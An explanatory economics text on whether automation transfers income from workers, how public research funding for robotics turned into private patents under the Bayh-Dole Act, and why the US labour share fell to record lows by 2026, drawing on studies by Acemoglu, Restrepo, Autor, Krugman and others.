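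In the earlier example, a robot does a $100 task for $60. Suppose the worker who used to do it could earn only $74 elsewhere. The firm saves $40, but the worker loses $26 in pay, so the economy as a whole gains only $14. If the robot costs $80, the firm still saves $20 and has a reason to install it, even though the worker loses $26 and the economy is $6 worse off. If the job had paid only the $74 the worker could earn elsewhere, the firm would have kept the worker.

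Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether automation removes well-paid jobs, using US data from 1980 to 2016 on changes in pay within detailed demographic groups. If it does, the lowest-paid members of an affected group should lose less, since they had no extra pay to lose. The best-paid may also lose less if machines cannot do their jobs. The biggest losses were between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within the affected groups, which fits this prediction.

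Acemoglu and Restrepo also looked for jobs that pay more than the worker's next-best option. They identified these jobs by higher pay for similar workers in some industries and occupations, large drops in pay after people lost their jobs, and low quit rates, since people rarely leave a job that pays unusually well. US workers in general moved away from such jobs, and the groups most exposed to automation moved further away from them. The results held when they allowed for minimum wages and for extra pay that compensates for unpleasant work.

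On average, the jobs that automation removed had paid about 35% more than the workers' next-best option, like the $100 and $74 in the example. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains 52% of the rise in wage inequality between demographic groups since 1980. Of those 52 percentage points, 10 come from the loss of this extra pay and 42 from lower demand for the affected workers.

The savings from automation would have raised US productivity by 3% over the 36 years, but the loss of well-paid jobs cancelled 60% to 90% of that gain, leaving a net increase of 0.3% to 1.3%. A large part of what firms saved was therefore a transfer from workers rather than a gain in efficiency.

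These numbers depend on the assumption that extra pay adjusts little when a machine becomes available. If workers could accept a pay cut to keep their jobs, firms would have less reason to automate wastefully. Extra pay is also difficult to distinguish from the reward for a skill that does not appear in the data. If the displaced workers were better at their jobs than similar people, their high pay was not a rent.

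The transfer does not necessarily go to robot owners either. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, firms compete for customers and machines sell for what they cost to produce, so there is no pure profit. The $26 that the worker loses reaches other people, including other workers, through cheaper goods. A firm with little competition could keep the $26 as profit, but we cannot tell from the pay data alone how often that happened.

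## Who paid for the research behind robots, and who received the return?

A royalty is an ordinary return only to the extent that the patent's owner paid for the research. In the earlier example, investors needed $120 million from each successful gripper to break even, which left a rent of $153 million. If taxpayers had paid half the cost of every project, investors would have needed only $60 million, and the rent would have been $213 million.

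### Public laboratories and private companies

Victor Scheinman designed the Stanford arm, an electric robot arm controlled by a computer, at Stanford University's AI laboratory in 1969. Most of the laboratory's money came from ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA. Unimation acquired the arm when it bought Scheinman's company, Vicarm. It then turned the design into a factory robot, the PUMA, with help from General Motors, which wanted a small arm for assembly work. Taxpayers had funded much of the early design, and private companies paid to make it reliable and sell it.

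Nobody collected a royalty on some of the most useful results, including a path-finding method called A*. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (now SRI International), a non-profit laboratory, developed it for Shakey, a mobile robot funded by ARPA, and published it in 1968. For each place the robot could go next, A* adds the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance still to go, and it explores the place with the lowest total first. It finds the shortest route as long as the estimates are never too high.

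A robot in an unfamiliar building also has to map the building while working out where it is. Keisner and colleagues credit the breakthrough on this problem to Randall Smith and Peter Cheeseman, who worked at SRI and the US space agency NASA in the mid-1980s. Their method treats the positions of the robot and the objects around it as linked estimates. When the robot sees a familiar object again, it corrects its estimates of its own position and of everything it has mapped since. Many robot companies still used versions of the method in 2015. Because competitors could all use it, none of them could charge extra for it, and much of the benefit probably reached buyers.

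In the late 1980s, SRI began to develop a robotic system that would let surgeons operate from a distance. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund US medical research, supported the early work. DARPA later paid for more because it hoped that surgeons could treat wounded soldiers without going to the battlefield. Intuitive Surgical licensed SRI's technology, developed better instruments, tested the robot on patients and in 2000 won clearance to sell it. The company has since earned far more than an ordinary return, mostly from hospitals rather than armies.

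DARPA also ran contests. In 2004, it offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed about 140 miles of desert fastest, but no vehicle got further than about seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course, and a Stanford team won $2 million. DARPA paid only the winning team, while universities and sponsors such as Volkswagen paid for most of the vehicles, including the ones that failed. Google later hired the Stanford team's leader to start its self-driving car project, but the prize gave DARPA no share in it.

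Universities have also produced companies directly. iRobot began as a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In late 2013, Google bought Meka Robotics, another MIT spin-off, and Schaft, a spin-off from the University of Tokyo. A Swiss federal university developed the Delta, a fast robot for packaging, and obtained 28 patents from the work.

In Denmark, the state received part of the gain. Universal Robots came out of the robotics cluster in Odense, had links to the Danish Technological Institute and received early government and seed funding. Teradyne bought the company in 2015 for $285 million, plus up to $65 million if it met certain targets. A state investment fund was an early shareholder, so it was paid for its stake in the sale.

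### Grants, purchases and prizes

Governments have supported robotics in many ways besides funding university research. Keisner and colleagues describe research contracts from agencies such as DARPA and NIH as the most important catalysts in the United States. Armies also buy robots before there is a commercial market for them. The US government often splits a military contract between one company that builds the machine and another that writes the software, so the companies learn from each other. But the military may keep a technology secret for years before anyone else can use it.

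A robot company often runs short of money between building a prototype and selling a finished product. Some governments pay to place prototypes with possible customers, and France set up a seed fund, Robolution Capital. The United States announced a national robotics programme in 2011, followed by France in 2013 and by the European Union, Japan, South Korea and China in 2015. Most of these programmes included pledges of specific sums for research, training or technology transfer. Some governments also offer tax breaks, although these may do more to move companies between countries than to produce inventions.

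Keisner and colleagues do not add up this support or compare it with private spending, so their account shows that governments were involved at most stages, but not what share of the total cost they paid.

### How a public grant becomes a private patent

Suppose a US agency gives a university a grant, and a researcher there invents a gripper. The researcher reports the invention to the university, which reports it to the agency. The university can then take title, meaning it owns the patent rights. If it does, it applies for a patent and licenses the invention to a company, often exclusively. The company pays royalties, which the university shares with the inventor.

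The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 gave this choice to universities, other non-profit organisations and small businesses, and President Reagan extended the policy to larger contractors in 1983. Before the Act, the government generally owned the inventions it had paid for, and it had accumulated some 28,000 patents, according to *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?* in Issues in Science and Technology. *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds* (Palmer, 2026) reports that companies had licensed fewer than 5% of them. This low figure is weaker evidence for the Act than it seems, because many of the patents covered inventions that defence contractors could have kept but did not want.

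The government keeps a free licence to use an invention it funded, or to have a contractor use it on the government's behalf. The army could therefore order robots with a publicly funded gripper without paying a royalty. A warehouse company does not get this free licence, even though its taxes helped pay for the research.

An agency also has "march-in" rights, which let it make the patent's owner license other companies in some circumstances, such as when the owner is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into use. No administration had ever used these rights, according to the Council for Innovation Promotion, a group that defends patents (cited in Zhang, 2025, *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents*). The Biden administration drafted guidance that would have let agencies march in over an unreasonable price, but did not finalize it. Without such a rule, a company with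 an exclusive licence can charge the full $40 a task for a gripper whose invention taxpayers helped fund.

Supporters reply that a company will not pay to develop a gripper if its competitors can copy the result. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which campaigns to protect the Act, says that the yearly number of patents on federally supported inventions has grown more than 70-fold since 1980. Universities owned about 60% of these patents by 2025 and the government 9%. Palmer reports that the coalition also credits research by universities and non-profits with $3.3 trillion of US output between 1996 and 2025. But this is gross output, which counts a motor once when its maker sells it and again as part of the finished robot. It also includes sales that might have happened without the Act.

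Some critics argue that exclusive licences hold back research because they stop other scientists and companies from using new basic knowledge. An invention can be a tool for later inventions as well as a product, so an exclusive licence on a new way to control robot hands could delay every other company that makes them. The case for exclusive rights is stronger when an invention has one obvious use and still needs expensive development.

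### How much do patents and productivity owe to public research?

Fleming, Greene and colleagues (2019) produced the best-known measure of the public contribution in *Government-funded research increasingly fuels innovation*. They examined US patents from 1926 onwards and traced links among tens of millions of documents. They counted a patent as relying on federal research if the government owned it, or if it acknowledged government support or directly cited a patent or scientific paper that did.

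By this measure, the share for US inventors peaked at 30.0% in 2011. In 2017 it was 28.2%, or 45,220 patents. That was twice as many patents as in 2008. The Defense Department supported more of these inventions than any other agency.

| Group of US patents | Share relying on federal research |
|---|---|
| US inventors, 2017 | 28.2% |
| Foreign inventors, 2017 | 12.4% |
| Start-ups with venture capital, 1976–2016 | 34.6% |
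| All companies, 1976–2016 | 21.7% |

Start-ups may depend more on public research because they cannot afford large laboratories. The patents that relied on federal research also seem to have been more important. Among company patents granted in 2010, those that relied on it averaged 6.33 citations from later patents within five years, compared with 4.42 for the others.

These figures do not mean that taxpayers paid for 28% of the research, because a company's patent on a gripper counts in full if it cites a single federally funded paper on touch sensors, even if the company paid for everything else. But the method misses less direct links, the training of engineers, and the many robotics inventions that companies keep secret. Fleming and colleagues did not estimate how many of the inventions would have appeared without public money.

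*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) estimates how public research affects productivity, meaning how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and capital. Congress may change research budgets in response to the economy, so a simple comparison of funding and productivity could mislead. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore reviewed the history of every major change in research funding at five federal agencies since the Second World War, kept the changes that Congress had made for reasons unrelated to the economy, and followed productivity for 15 years after each one.

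In the latest version of the study, from December 2025, extra money for non-defence research raised productivity slowly, and the effects were clearest after eight to 15 years. Some of this gain came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built in the same period. After allowing for that, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that a 1% increase in the government's total stock of research raises business productivity by about 0.11%, if all the increase is in non-defence research. They calculate that such research returned between 140% and 210% a year and accounted for about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the war.

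A rough calculation shows how the return can be so high. The stock of non-defence research has averaged about 3.9% of annual national output, so making it 1% larger costs about 0.04% of output. That raises productivity by about 0.06%, by the study's estimates. If the whole economy benefited as much as businesses did, annual output would be higher by about one and a half times the original cost until the knowledge went out of date.

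But the result may not apply to robots. Fieldhouse and Mertens could not establish how large an effect defence research had on productivity, or even whether the effect was positive. Defence money goes largely into developing particular weapons, often in secret, whereas much of DARPA's work with universities was open. So the benefits of DARPA's robot research may have been more like those of civilian research, but the study cannot confirm this.

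A high return for the economy also doesn't show who received it. The gripper raises productivity by the same amount whether the saving goes to buyers or to the patent's owner.

### Public risk and private reward

Lazonick and Mazzucato (2013) argue in *The risk-reward nexus in the innovation-inequality relationship* that too much of the return goes to people who took little of the risk. Innovation is uncertain, builds on earlier work, and depends on many contributors. Taxpayers often pay at the beginning, when failure is most likely, and employees put in extra effort in the hope of a career. The income arrives years later, when executives, venture capitalists and financiers may control the company and can claim more than they put in.

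Lazonick and Mazzucato also reject the idea that shareholders deserve the profit because only they have no guaranteed return. Most shareholders buy existing shares from other investors, so their money doesn't fund the company's research. Companies often pay money to shareholders by buying back their own shares. Over about ten years, 459 large US companies spent $2.6 trillion on buybacks, or 54% of their net income, and paid out another 40% as dividends.

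They call what these people receive "value extraction" rather than "rent", because they associate rent with control of something scarce, while innovation creates something new. Much of it would still count as rent in the usual economic sense.

Critics of this argument point out that development costs much more than research. IPWatchdog's *Taxpayers are Already Getting a Good Bang for Their University Research Buck* (2025) describes federally funded patents as only the beginning of the work. An industry lawyer quoted in Bio.News' *Bayh-Dole at 45* says private investors pay for close to 70% of medical research and development. No comparable figure exists for robots, but Unimation's long wait for its first profit fits the critics' argument.

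Counting only the costs of a successful product can hide much of the public's contribution. Suppose the government pays $10 million for each of 20 university projects on robot hands, and two of them lead to a promising gripper. Companies spend $90 million developing each gripper, and one reaches the market. The successful gripper cost taxpayers $10 million and its company $90 million, so the public share looks like 10%. Once we count the failures, taxpayers have spent $200 million and companies $180 million, and the public share is 53%. That share would be lower if the other projects had also produced something useful.

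The public also benefits as users. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept about 2.2% of the benefit from their innovations suggests that, on average, most of the return on public research reaches other people. A* and the mapping methods are good examples. The argument is weaker for Intuitive Surgical, which has kept its margins high.

Taxes also return some of the gain. If a dollar of non-defence research adds $1.40 to output each year and the federal government collects about 17% of output in taxes, it receives about 24 cents a year. Once the benefits had arrived, the government could recover the dollar in a little over four years. But workers and consumers pay much of that tax, so the owners who gained most have not necessarily paid the public back. New Statesman's *New Times* argues that some of the companies that benefit most from innovation pay little tax. Lazonick and Mazzucato add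 that the top US tax rate on capital gains fell from about 40% to 16% between 1976 and 2006.

Lazonick and Mazzucato propose that the state receive a direct return on top of normal taxes. The government could keep a "golden share" of the income from patents it had helped to finance, or make research loans that companies repay only if they succeed. IFS's *The inclusive entrepreneurial state* (2022) restates the case for sharing both risks and rewards. The size of the public's share is difficult to set because, as Lazonick and Mazzucato accept, each contribution is hard to measure precisely. Too large a share could also stop companies from developing the invention at all.

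### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

The National Science Foundation pays for much university research on robots. In 2025, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget by more than half, but Congress rejected most of the cut. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that US productivity would be 0.2% to 0.4% higher after seven years or more if Congress funded all the research increases it authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

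The administration also ended all of Harvard University's federal grants in 2025. A court restored them, and the administration appealed. Moody (2026) reports in *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings* that the two sides were back in court in October 2026. A proposed rule would let agencies cancel grants and contracts more freely. The Bayh-Dole Coalition's *The Bayh-Dole Bulletin* calls such cancellations arbitrary. In July 2026, the White House science office proposed long-term grants and suggested paying some of them directly to scientists instead of their institutions. The Bayh-Dole Coalition (2026) welcomed the idea of long-term grants but warned that paying scientists directly could make it harder to turn research into products.

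Some officials also wanted a share of the income from research. In August 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Harvard accusing it of breaking the Bayh–Dole rules and began the march-in process. A month later, he said in an interview that if public money leads to a patent, "the United States of America taxpayer should get half the benefit" (Axios, *Lutnick says U.S. should take a chunk of universities' patent revenue*, 2025). Zhang reports that a standards agency in Lutnick's department then announced research funding that might require recipients to pay royalties or share revenue.

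Half of American universities' patent income would fund Social Security, the public pension system, for about eight hours, although Lutnick said that a half share would pay for it. Universities earned about $2.7 billion from patents in 2024, according to ITIF's *Taxing University Royalties Would Deliver Few Benefits but Great Harms* (2025). Half of that is $1.35 billion, while Social Security costs about $1.5 trillion a year. ITIF also cites an estimate that university research parks alone generated $33 billion in federal taxes in a year, though some of the companies there would have paid tax wherever they were.

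Universities' patent income is only about 5% of the $50 billion that Lutnick said the government gives them. Any large private gains from public research must therefore go mainly to the companies that use it, and a claim on university royalties would capture little of them. Universities could collect more if they made companies bid for exclusive licences, since a company would bid up to the profit it expected. But nobody knows at the time of bidding which inventions will succeed, so the bids might still be low.

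Chan and Tierney (2026), in *Is the Government's Claim to University Patent Royalties a Better Deal*, see possible benefits in a carefully designed federal share of royalties, including stronger patent enforcement. Supporters of the Bayh-Dole Act reply that Congress considered profit-sharing before 1980 and dropped it because agencies expected it to discourage companies from taking licences.

Some evidence comes from NIH, which in 1989 began to require reasonable prices for drugs that came out of its research agreements and licences. *The Misuse of the Bayh-Dole Act and the Folly of Price Controls* argues that this requirement caused such agreements to collapse. NIH dropped the condition in 1995, then introduced a new affordability condition in 2025 for licences on its own scientists' inventions. A limit on prices would pass the gain to buyers, while a share of royalties would pass it to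 the government.

Governments also took shares in companies. In August 2025, the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, paying largely with grants it had already promised. US taxpayers will gain or lose as the share price rises or falls. Danish taxpayers gained from Universal Robots in this way. That year, China also announced a state-backed venture fund intended to raise about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for technologies including robotics and AI.

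The US government also arranged to take a share of Nvidia's chip sales in China in return for permission to export the chips, as UC Irvine (2025) noted in a digest of research news. The government can demand this payment because it controls the export licences, so the income is not a return on public research.

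## Has automation lowered the share of income that goes to workers?

US workers received 52.7% of the value of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The previous low was set one quarter earlier, as the Bureau reported in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In early 2000, workers received about 64%.

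Automation could explain the fall in the labour share, since it lowers that share even when competition forces firms to pass every saving on to buyers. Weaker unions, trade with low-wage countries and higher markups could also explain it, and some of the fall comes from how statisticians measure the share.

### How far the share has fallen

| Period | Labour share of US nonfarm business output |
|---|---|
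| Last quarter of 1960 (the peak) | 66.2% |
| 1980s, average | 62.4% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Since the start of 2020, average | 55.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

The peak comes from a chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), the averages from Scheid (2026) at S&P Global, and the figure for 2000 from Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). Crosby took that figure from a 2017 Bureau article, so later revisions may have changed it slightly.

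Workers' share of income falls whenever productivity grows faster than pay after inflation, as the economist Jared Bernstein explains in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* on his blog, econjared. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay and benefits rose by only 0.7% after inflation. In November, *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data site, FRED, showed a 1.6% fall in the labour share over the same year, close to the gap of 1.7 percentage points between productivity and pay growth.

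The Bureau revises these numbers often. It first put the share for early 2026 at 54.1%, the figure Indeed Hiring Lab reported, and later lowered it to 53.7%. A new record low by a tenth of a percentage point therefore means very little, but the fall of 11 points since 2000 is far too large for revisions of this size to explain.

### What the headline number leaves out

The Bureau's number covers only nonfarm business, so it excludes households, farms and government, as Mullin (2019) points out in *Three Measures of Labor's Share*. News reports often describe it as a share of the whole economy. Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) calls it a share of GDP, and Phillips's headline calls it a share of national income.

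Employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, all the income generated by production, is a measure that does cover the whole economy. The share was 58% in 1980, according to Wall Street Journal figures summarised on Slashdot. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), so 2026 may be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half. But this measure doesn't count any of self-employed people's earnings as labour income.

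Self-employment complicates every measure of workers' share of income. A plumber who earns $90,000 from her own business is paid partly for her work and partly for the money she has invested in a van and tools, and nobody records the split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees. If she works 2,000 hours and employees average $35 an hour, it counts $70,000 as labour income and $20,000 as capital income. If her skill later brings in $120,000 for the same hours, the extra $30,000 is counted as capital income. In a review of the evidence, the Bureau (2016) reported that at least a third of the drop in its measure, and possibly half, came from this method; the rest was a real fall in workers' share.

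*There is power in general equilibrium* (2023) argues that the Bureau's series may instead understate the fall in workers' share of income since the late 1970s, because the series includes self-employed income and relies on doubtful estimates of pay in some service industries.

Looking only at corporations, which leaves out the self-employed, does not solve the problem, because tax law has changed who counts as a corporation. Since a reform in 1986, many owners of consultancies, medical practices and similar firms have saved tax by using "pass-throughs", whose profits the owners report on their personal tax returns. An owner who used to take a salary of $500,000 can now take much of it as profit for the same work. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022) estimate in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* that this shift explains a third of the fall in the corporate labour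 share between 1978 and 2017. The Becker Friedman Institute gives the fall as five points, from 62.9% to 57.9%, so the shift leaves about 3.4 points unexplained.

Depreciation, the yearly loss of value as machines wear out or become obsolete, affects the level of the labour share even more. Suppose a firm adds $100 of value, pays $55 in wages and needs $15 to replace machines. Its labour share is 55% of gross value added, but 65% of the $85 left to spend. The Tax Foundation calculates that capital receives at most 31.7% of US income after depreciation, even if all self-employed income counts as capital income, which would leave workers at least 68%.

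Depreciation can also affect the trend. If the same firm buys more computers, its depreciation might rise to $20 while wages fall to $52. The gross share drops by three points, but the net share is still 65%. The net share is the better guide to who is getting richer, though the gross share remains more useful for judging how much work machines have taken over.

Tariffs and sales taxes lower the Bureau's figure too, because they are part of the price of output but go to the government. If a firm with $100 of output and $55 of wages adds a $2 tariff to its prices, its labour share falls from 55% to 53.9%, although neither the workers nor the owners have gained or lost. The economist Joel Prakken removes these taxes in *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026) and still finds that the share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022.

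Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, adds that rental income has grown faster than wages, and that much of this is rent that the national accounts treat homeowners as paying to themselves. This affects measures of the whole economy, but it cannot explain the fall in the Bureau's measure, which excludes households.

| Measure of the US labour share | Earlier | Later |
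|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm business output | 63.9% (2000) | 52.7% (late 2026) |
| Nonfarm business, without taxes on output | 69% (2000) | 61% (2022) |
| Employees' pay in gross domestic income | 58% (1980) | 49.6% (late 2026) |
| GDP, without self-employed income and net taxes on output | 69% (1970) | 62% (2020) |
| Corporations | 62.9% (about 1980) | 57.9% (2017) |

*The Micro-Aggregated Profit Share* (2023), the source for the fourth row, finds that most of the fall came after 2000. Every measure in the table shows a fall, although their levels differ by many points. In the two studies that correct for how business owners' income is classified, between half and two-thirds of the fall remains.

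### Other rich countries

*Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025) describes the fall in workers' share of income, or the labour share, as common to the United States, the large European economies and China since the 1980s. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) compares the United States with Japan, Britain and nine other European countries. In those eleven countries, the average labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, by 0.06% a year. Both accounts can be true if most of Europe's fall came before 1995.

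This weakens the case that robots caused most of the fall in workers' share of income in the United States. The International Federation of Robotics counts more industrial robots per factory worker in Germany and Japan than in the United States, so a large effect of robots should be at least as visible there. But an average over eleven countries can hide falls in some of them, and strong unions or other institutions may have offset the effect of robots.

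Computers may have mattered more than robots. *The Race between Technology and Woman* (2020) studied rich countries between 1980 and 2005 and found that less-skilled men accounted for almost all of the decline in labour's share of income, while skilled workers' share rose. Growth in computing and communications equipment contributed significantly to both changes.

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, gives the best-known explanation of this kind. It attributes about half of the worldwide fall in labour's share to cheaper equipment. This explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between equipment and labour above 1. Suppose equipment becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages. At an elasticity of 1.25, firms use about 14% more equipment relative to labour, so their spending on it rises by about 3% relative to wages and labour's share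 falls. At an elasticity of 0.75, they use only about 8% more, so their relative spending on equipment falls by about 3% and labour's share rises.

Autor and Kausik estimate an elasticity of 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries, which would mean that cheaper equipment alone raised the labour share. Automation could still have lowered it, because in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model an industry's labour share falls when a robot takes over a whole task, whatever the elasticity.

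### What happened where robots arrived

National trends have too many causes for economists to isolate the effect of robots, so they compare places, industries or firms that received many robots with others that received few.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and followed them from 1990 to 2007. They calculated each area's exposure to robots from the industries it specialised in and how quickly those industries had adopted robots in Europe. Using European adoption helps to rule out local conditions in America as the cause of both robot purchases and job losses. Employment and wages did worse in the more exposed areas. After allowing for the cheaper goods that other areas receive, they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

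The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers in that period, and the estimates imply that this lowered total wages by about 0.7%. By a rough calculation, a labour share of 62% would have fallen by less than half a percentage point if output stayed the same, or by about one point if the robots also raised output by 1%. Either way, robots account for a small part of the long decline.

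In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues used a similar method for German regions between 1994 and 2014 and found no effect on total employment. An earlier version estimated that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, or some 275,000 in all, but new jobs in services made up for the loss. Existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employers and moved to other tasks, while young people found fewer openings. In the regions exposed to robots, output per worker rose and the labour share fell.

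The labour share can therefore fall without a loss of jobs. David Autor and Anna Salomons found the same across countries in *Is Automation Labor Share-Displacing?* (2018), which followed 28 industries in 18 rich countries over about four decades. They measured technical progress by the productivity growth an industry had in common across countries, rather than by counting robots. Progress reduced both employment and the labour share in the industry where it occurred. Growth in customers' industries and in total demand more than made up for the lost jobs, but nothing offset the fall in the labour share.

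Autor and Salomons's measure covers any improvement in productivity, including better management, so it doesn't isolate automation. They concluded that automation could explain a substantial part of the fall in labour's share over three decades, but not why the fall sped up in the 2000s.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks*, the source of the task model, suggests that the pace changed because automation displaced more labour and new tasks made up for less of the loss. By their estimate, automation reduced demand for US labour by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987, and new tasks for people restored almost all of it. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced demand by about 0.7% a year, and new tasks restored only half of that. But they inferred both effects largely from movements in industries' labour shares, which would also fall if firms raised their markups, so the estimates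 could wrongly attribute the effect of higher markups to automation.

### From one firm to the whole economy

Studies of individual firms find the largest effects. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015, of which 598 adopted robots. The adopters' labour share fell by about four percentage points compared with similar firms. The adopters also produced more and hired more people, but their competitors shrank, and industries with more adoption lost jobs overall.

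A four-point drop in the workers' share of income at these firms has a much smaller effect on the national share. The firms produced about 20% of French manufacturing output, so the direct effect on manufacturing was a little under one point. Manufacturing is roughly a tenth of the French economy, so the direct effect nationally was about a tenth of a point. Buyers may also spend what they save on services that employ many people, which would raise the national share again.

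Workers' share of national income can also fall by more than their share at any one firm. Suppose one firm pays workers 40% of its value added and another pays 80%, and each adds $100 of value. Together they pay workers 60%. If the first grows to $150 and the second shrinks to $50, they pay $100 out of $200, or 50%, although neither firm has changed the share it pays.

Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent found in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline* (2021) that the labour share of US manufacturing fell by about 20 percentage points between 1967 and 2012, while the typical factory's share rose by about three. Output had shifted to factories where the labour share was low. Robots may have helped those factories grow, as they did in France, but factories can also grow because of better products, stronger brands or less competition, and the shift in output looks the same whatever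 the cause.

### Did the fall come too early for AI?

Most of the decline came before current AI existed. The Bureau's labour share index, which sets 2017 at 100, stood at 93.7 in the third quarter of 2026, according to FRED's November figures. This implies that the share was about 56% in 2017. So roughly two-thirds of the fall since 2000 had happened by 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

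Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, makes a similar objection in Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026). Daco thinks the productivity gains behind the low share came from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment, which would be evidence against AI as the cause but not against automation in general.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a November speech that workers' share of US national income began to fall in 2001, fell faster after the pandemic and dropped particularly steeply in the past year. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr considers the decline real even after adjustments for how income is classified. But he has seen "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

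Tariffs could account for some of the recent drop. By Prakken's measure, which excludes tariffs, the labour share did not fall between the release of ChatGPT and the first quarter of 2026, though he expected AI to lower it eventually. The official index has since dropped by almost another 2%, or about one percentage point, so his conclusion may not hold with the newer figures.

Industrial robots are an unlikely cause of the recent drop, because most of them are used in factories, where productivity has grown little. US manufacturing productivity has risen by only 0.3% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and it fell by 0.1% in the latest year. Labour costs per unit of factory output rose by 5.2% in that year, so the labour share in manufacturing could have fallen only if manufacturers raised their prices by more than that.

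### Krugman on data centres

Paul Krugman also dates the decline to about 25 years ago, but in October 2026 he argued that AI would speed it up even if the software replaced no workers, because the money spent on data centres would otherwise have gone to equipment that requires more workers.

According to Krugman's *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026), a typical large data centre for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The average US worker uses about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, so the same $8.2 billion spent elsewhere would equip more than 10,000 workers, about a hundred times as many. Krugman cites a forecast that the largest technology companies will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres through 2032, and estimates that this capital will employ about ten million fewer people than it would have in other uses.

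In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) expects the affected people to work elsewhere, but with less equipment and less bargaining power. He does not expect ten million more unemployed. He expects wage growth to slow and thinks real wages could fall. He was more sceptical in June, before the scale of the spending was clear.

The argument depends on whether data centres displace other investment. When an economy is near full employment, heavy borrowing for one purpose pushes up interest rates and makes other projects too expensive. Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, shows that business investment in information technology has risen sharply as a share of GDP since the start of 2023, while all other business investment has fallen. Construction of houses, offices and factories has weakened too. High interest rates hardly slow the AI companies, because chips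 lose their value within a few years whatever the interest rate. Other investment rose during the technology boom of the 1990s, mainly because foreigners lent America the money. Krugman finds no sign of such an inflow now.

The timing fits, but other investment could also have fallen because of tariffs or because interest rates rose for other reasons. The ten million figure is even less certain, because $700,000 per worker is an average across assets that differ greatly. A finished house employs almost nobody, so moving money from housing to data centres eliminates few permanent jobs, and Krugman says housing is one of the sectors that have lost most. Much of the $10 trillion will also go to replacing worn-out or outdated chips, so the data centres standing in 2032 will be worth far less than the total spent on them.

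Lower demand for labour would reduce wages, but the labour share also depends on what the data centres earn. If they earn a lot, nearly all of it will be capital income and labour's share will fall. If they turn out to be a bad investment, workers elsewhere will still have less equipment and lower pay, but total income will also be lower, so labour's share may hardly change.

### Could a lower share mean higher wages?

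Autor and Kausik are much more optimistic about automation, although they also expect it to lower the labour share. Pay can still rise if output grows enough to offset the smaller share. If the share drops from 60% to 58%, output per hour has to grow by about 3.4% to keep the average wage unchanged.

The average wage is normally highest at some labour share between 0% and 100%. Autor and Kausik prove that this share depends only on how much capital there is per hour worked. More automation raises the average wage while the labour share is above this level, but lowers it once the share is below, because the loss of share then outweighs the extra output.

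They estimate that the actual share is above this level in all twelve countries. For the United States, they calculate that a 1% fall in the labour share, for instance from 60% to 59.4%, raises the average wage by 2.4%. On this estimate, the falling share produced about 16% of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries, where the share rose, wages grew about 6% less than they otherwise would have.

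The proof assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, so doubling both workers and capital doubles output. It compares economies with the same amount of capital per hour worked. The estimates also assume that a standard formula links output to capital and labour, and that general productivity stays the same when the labour share changes.

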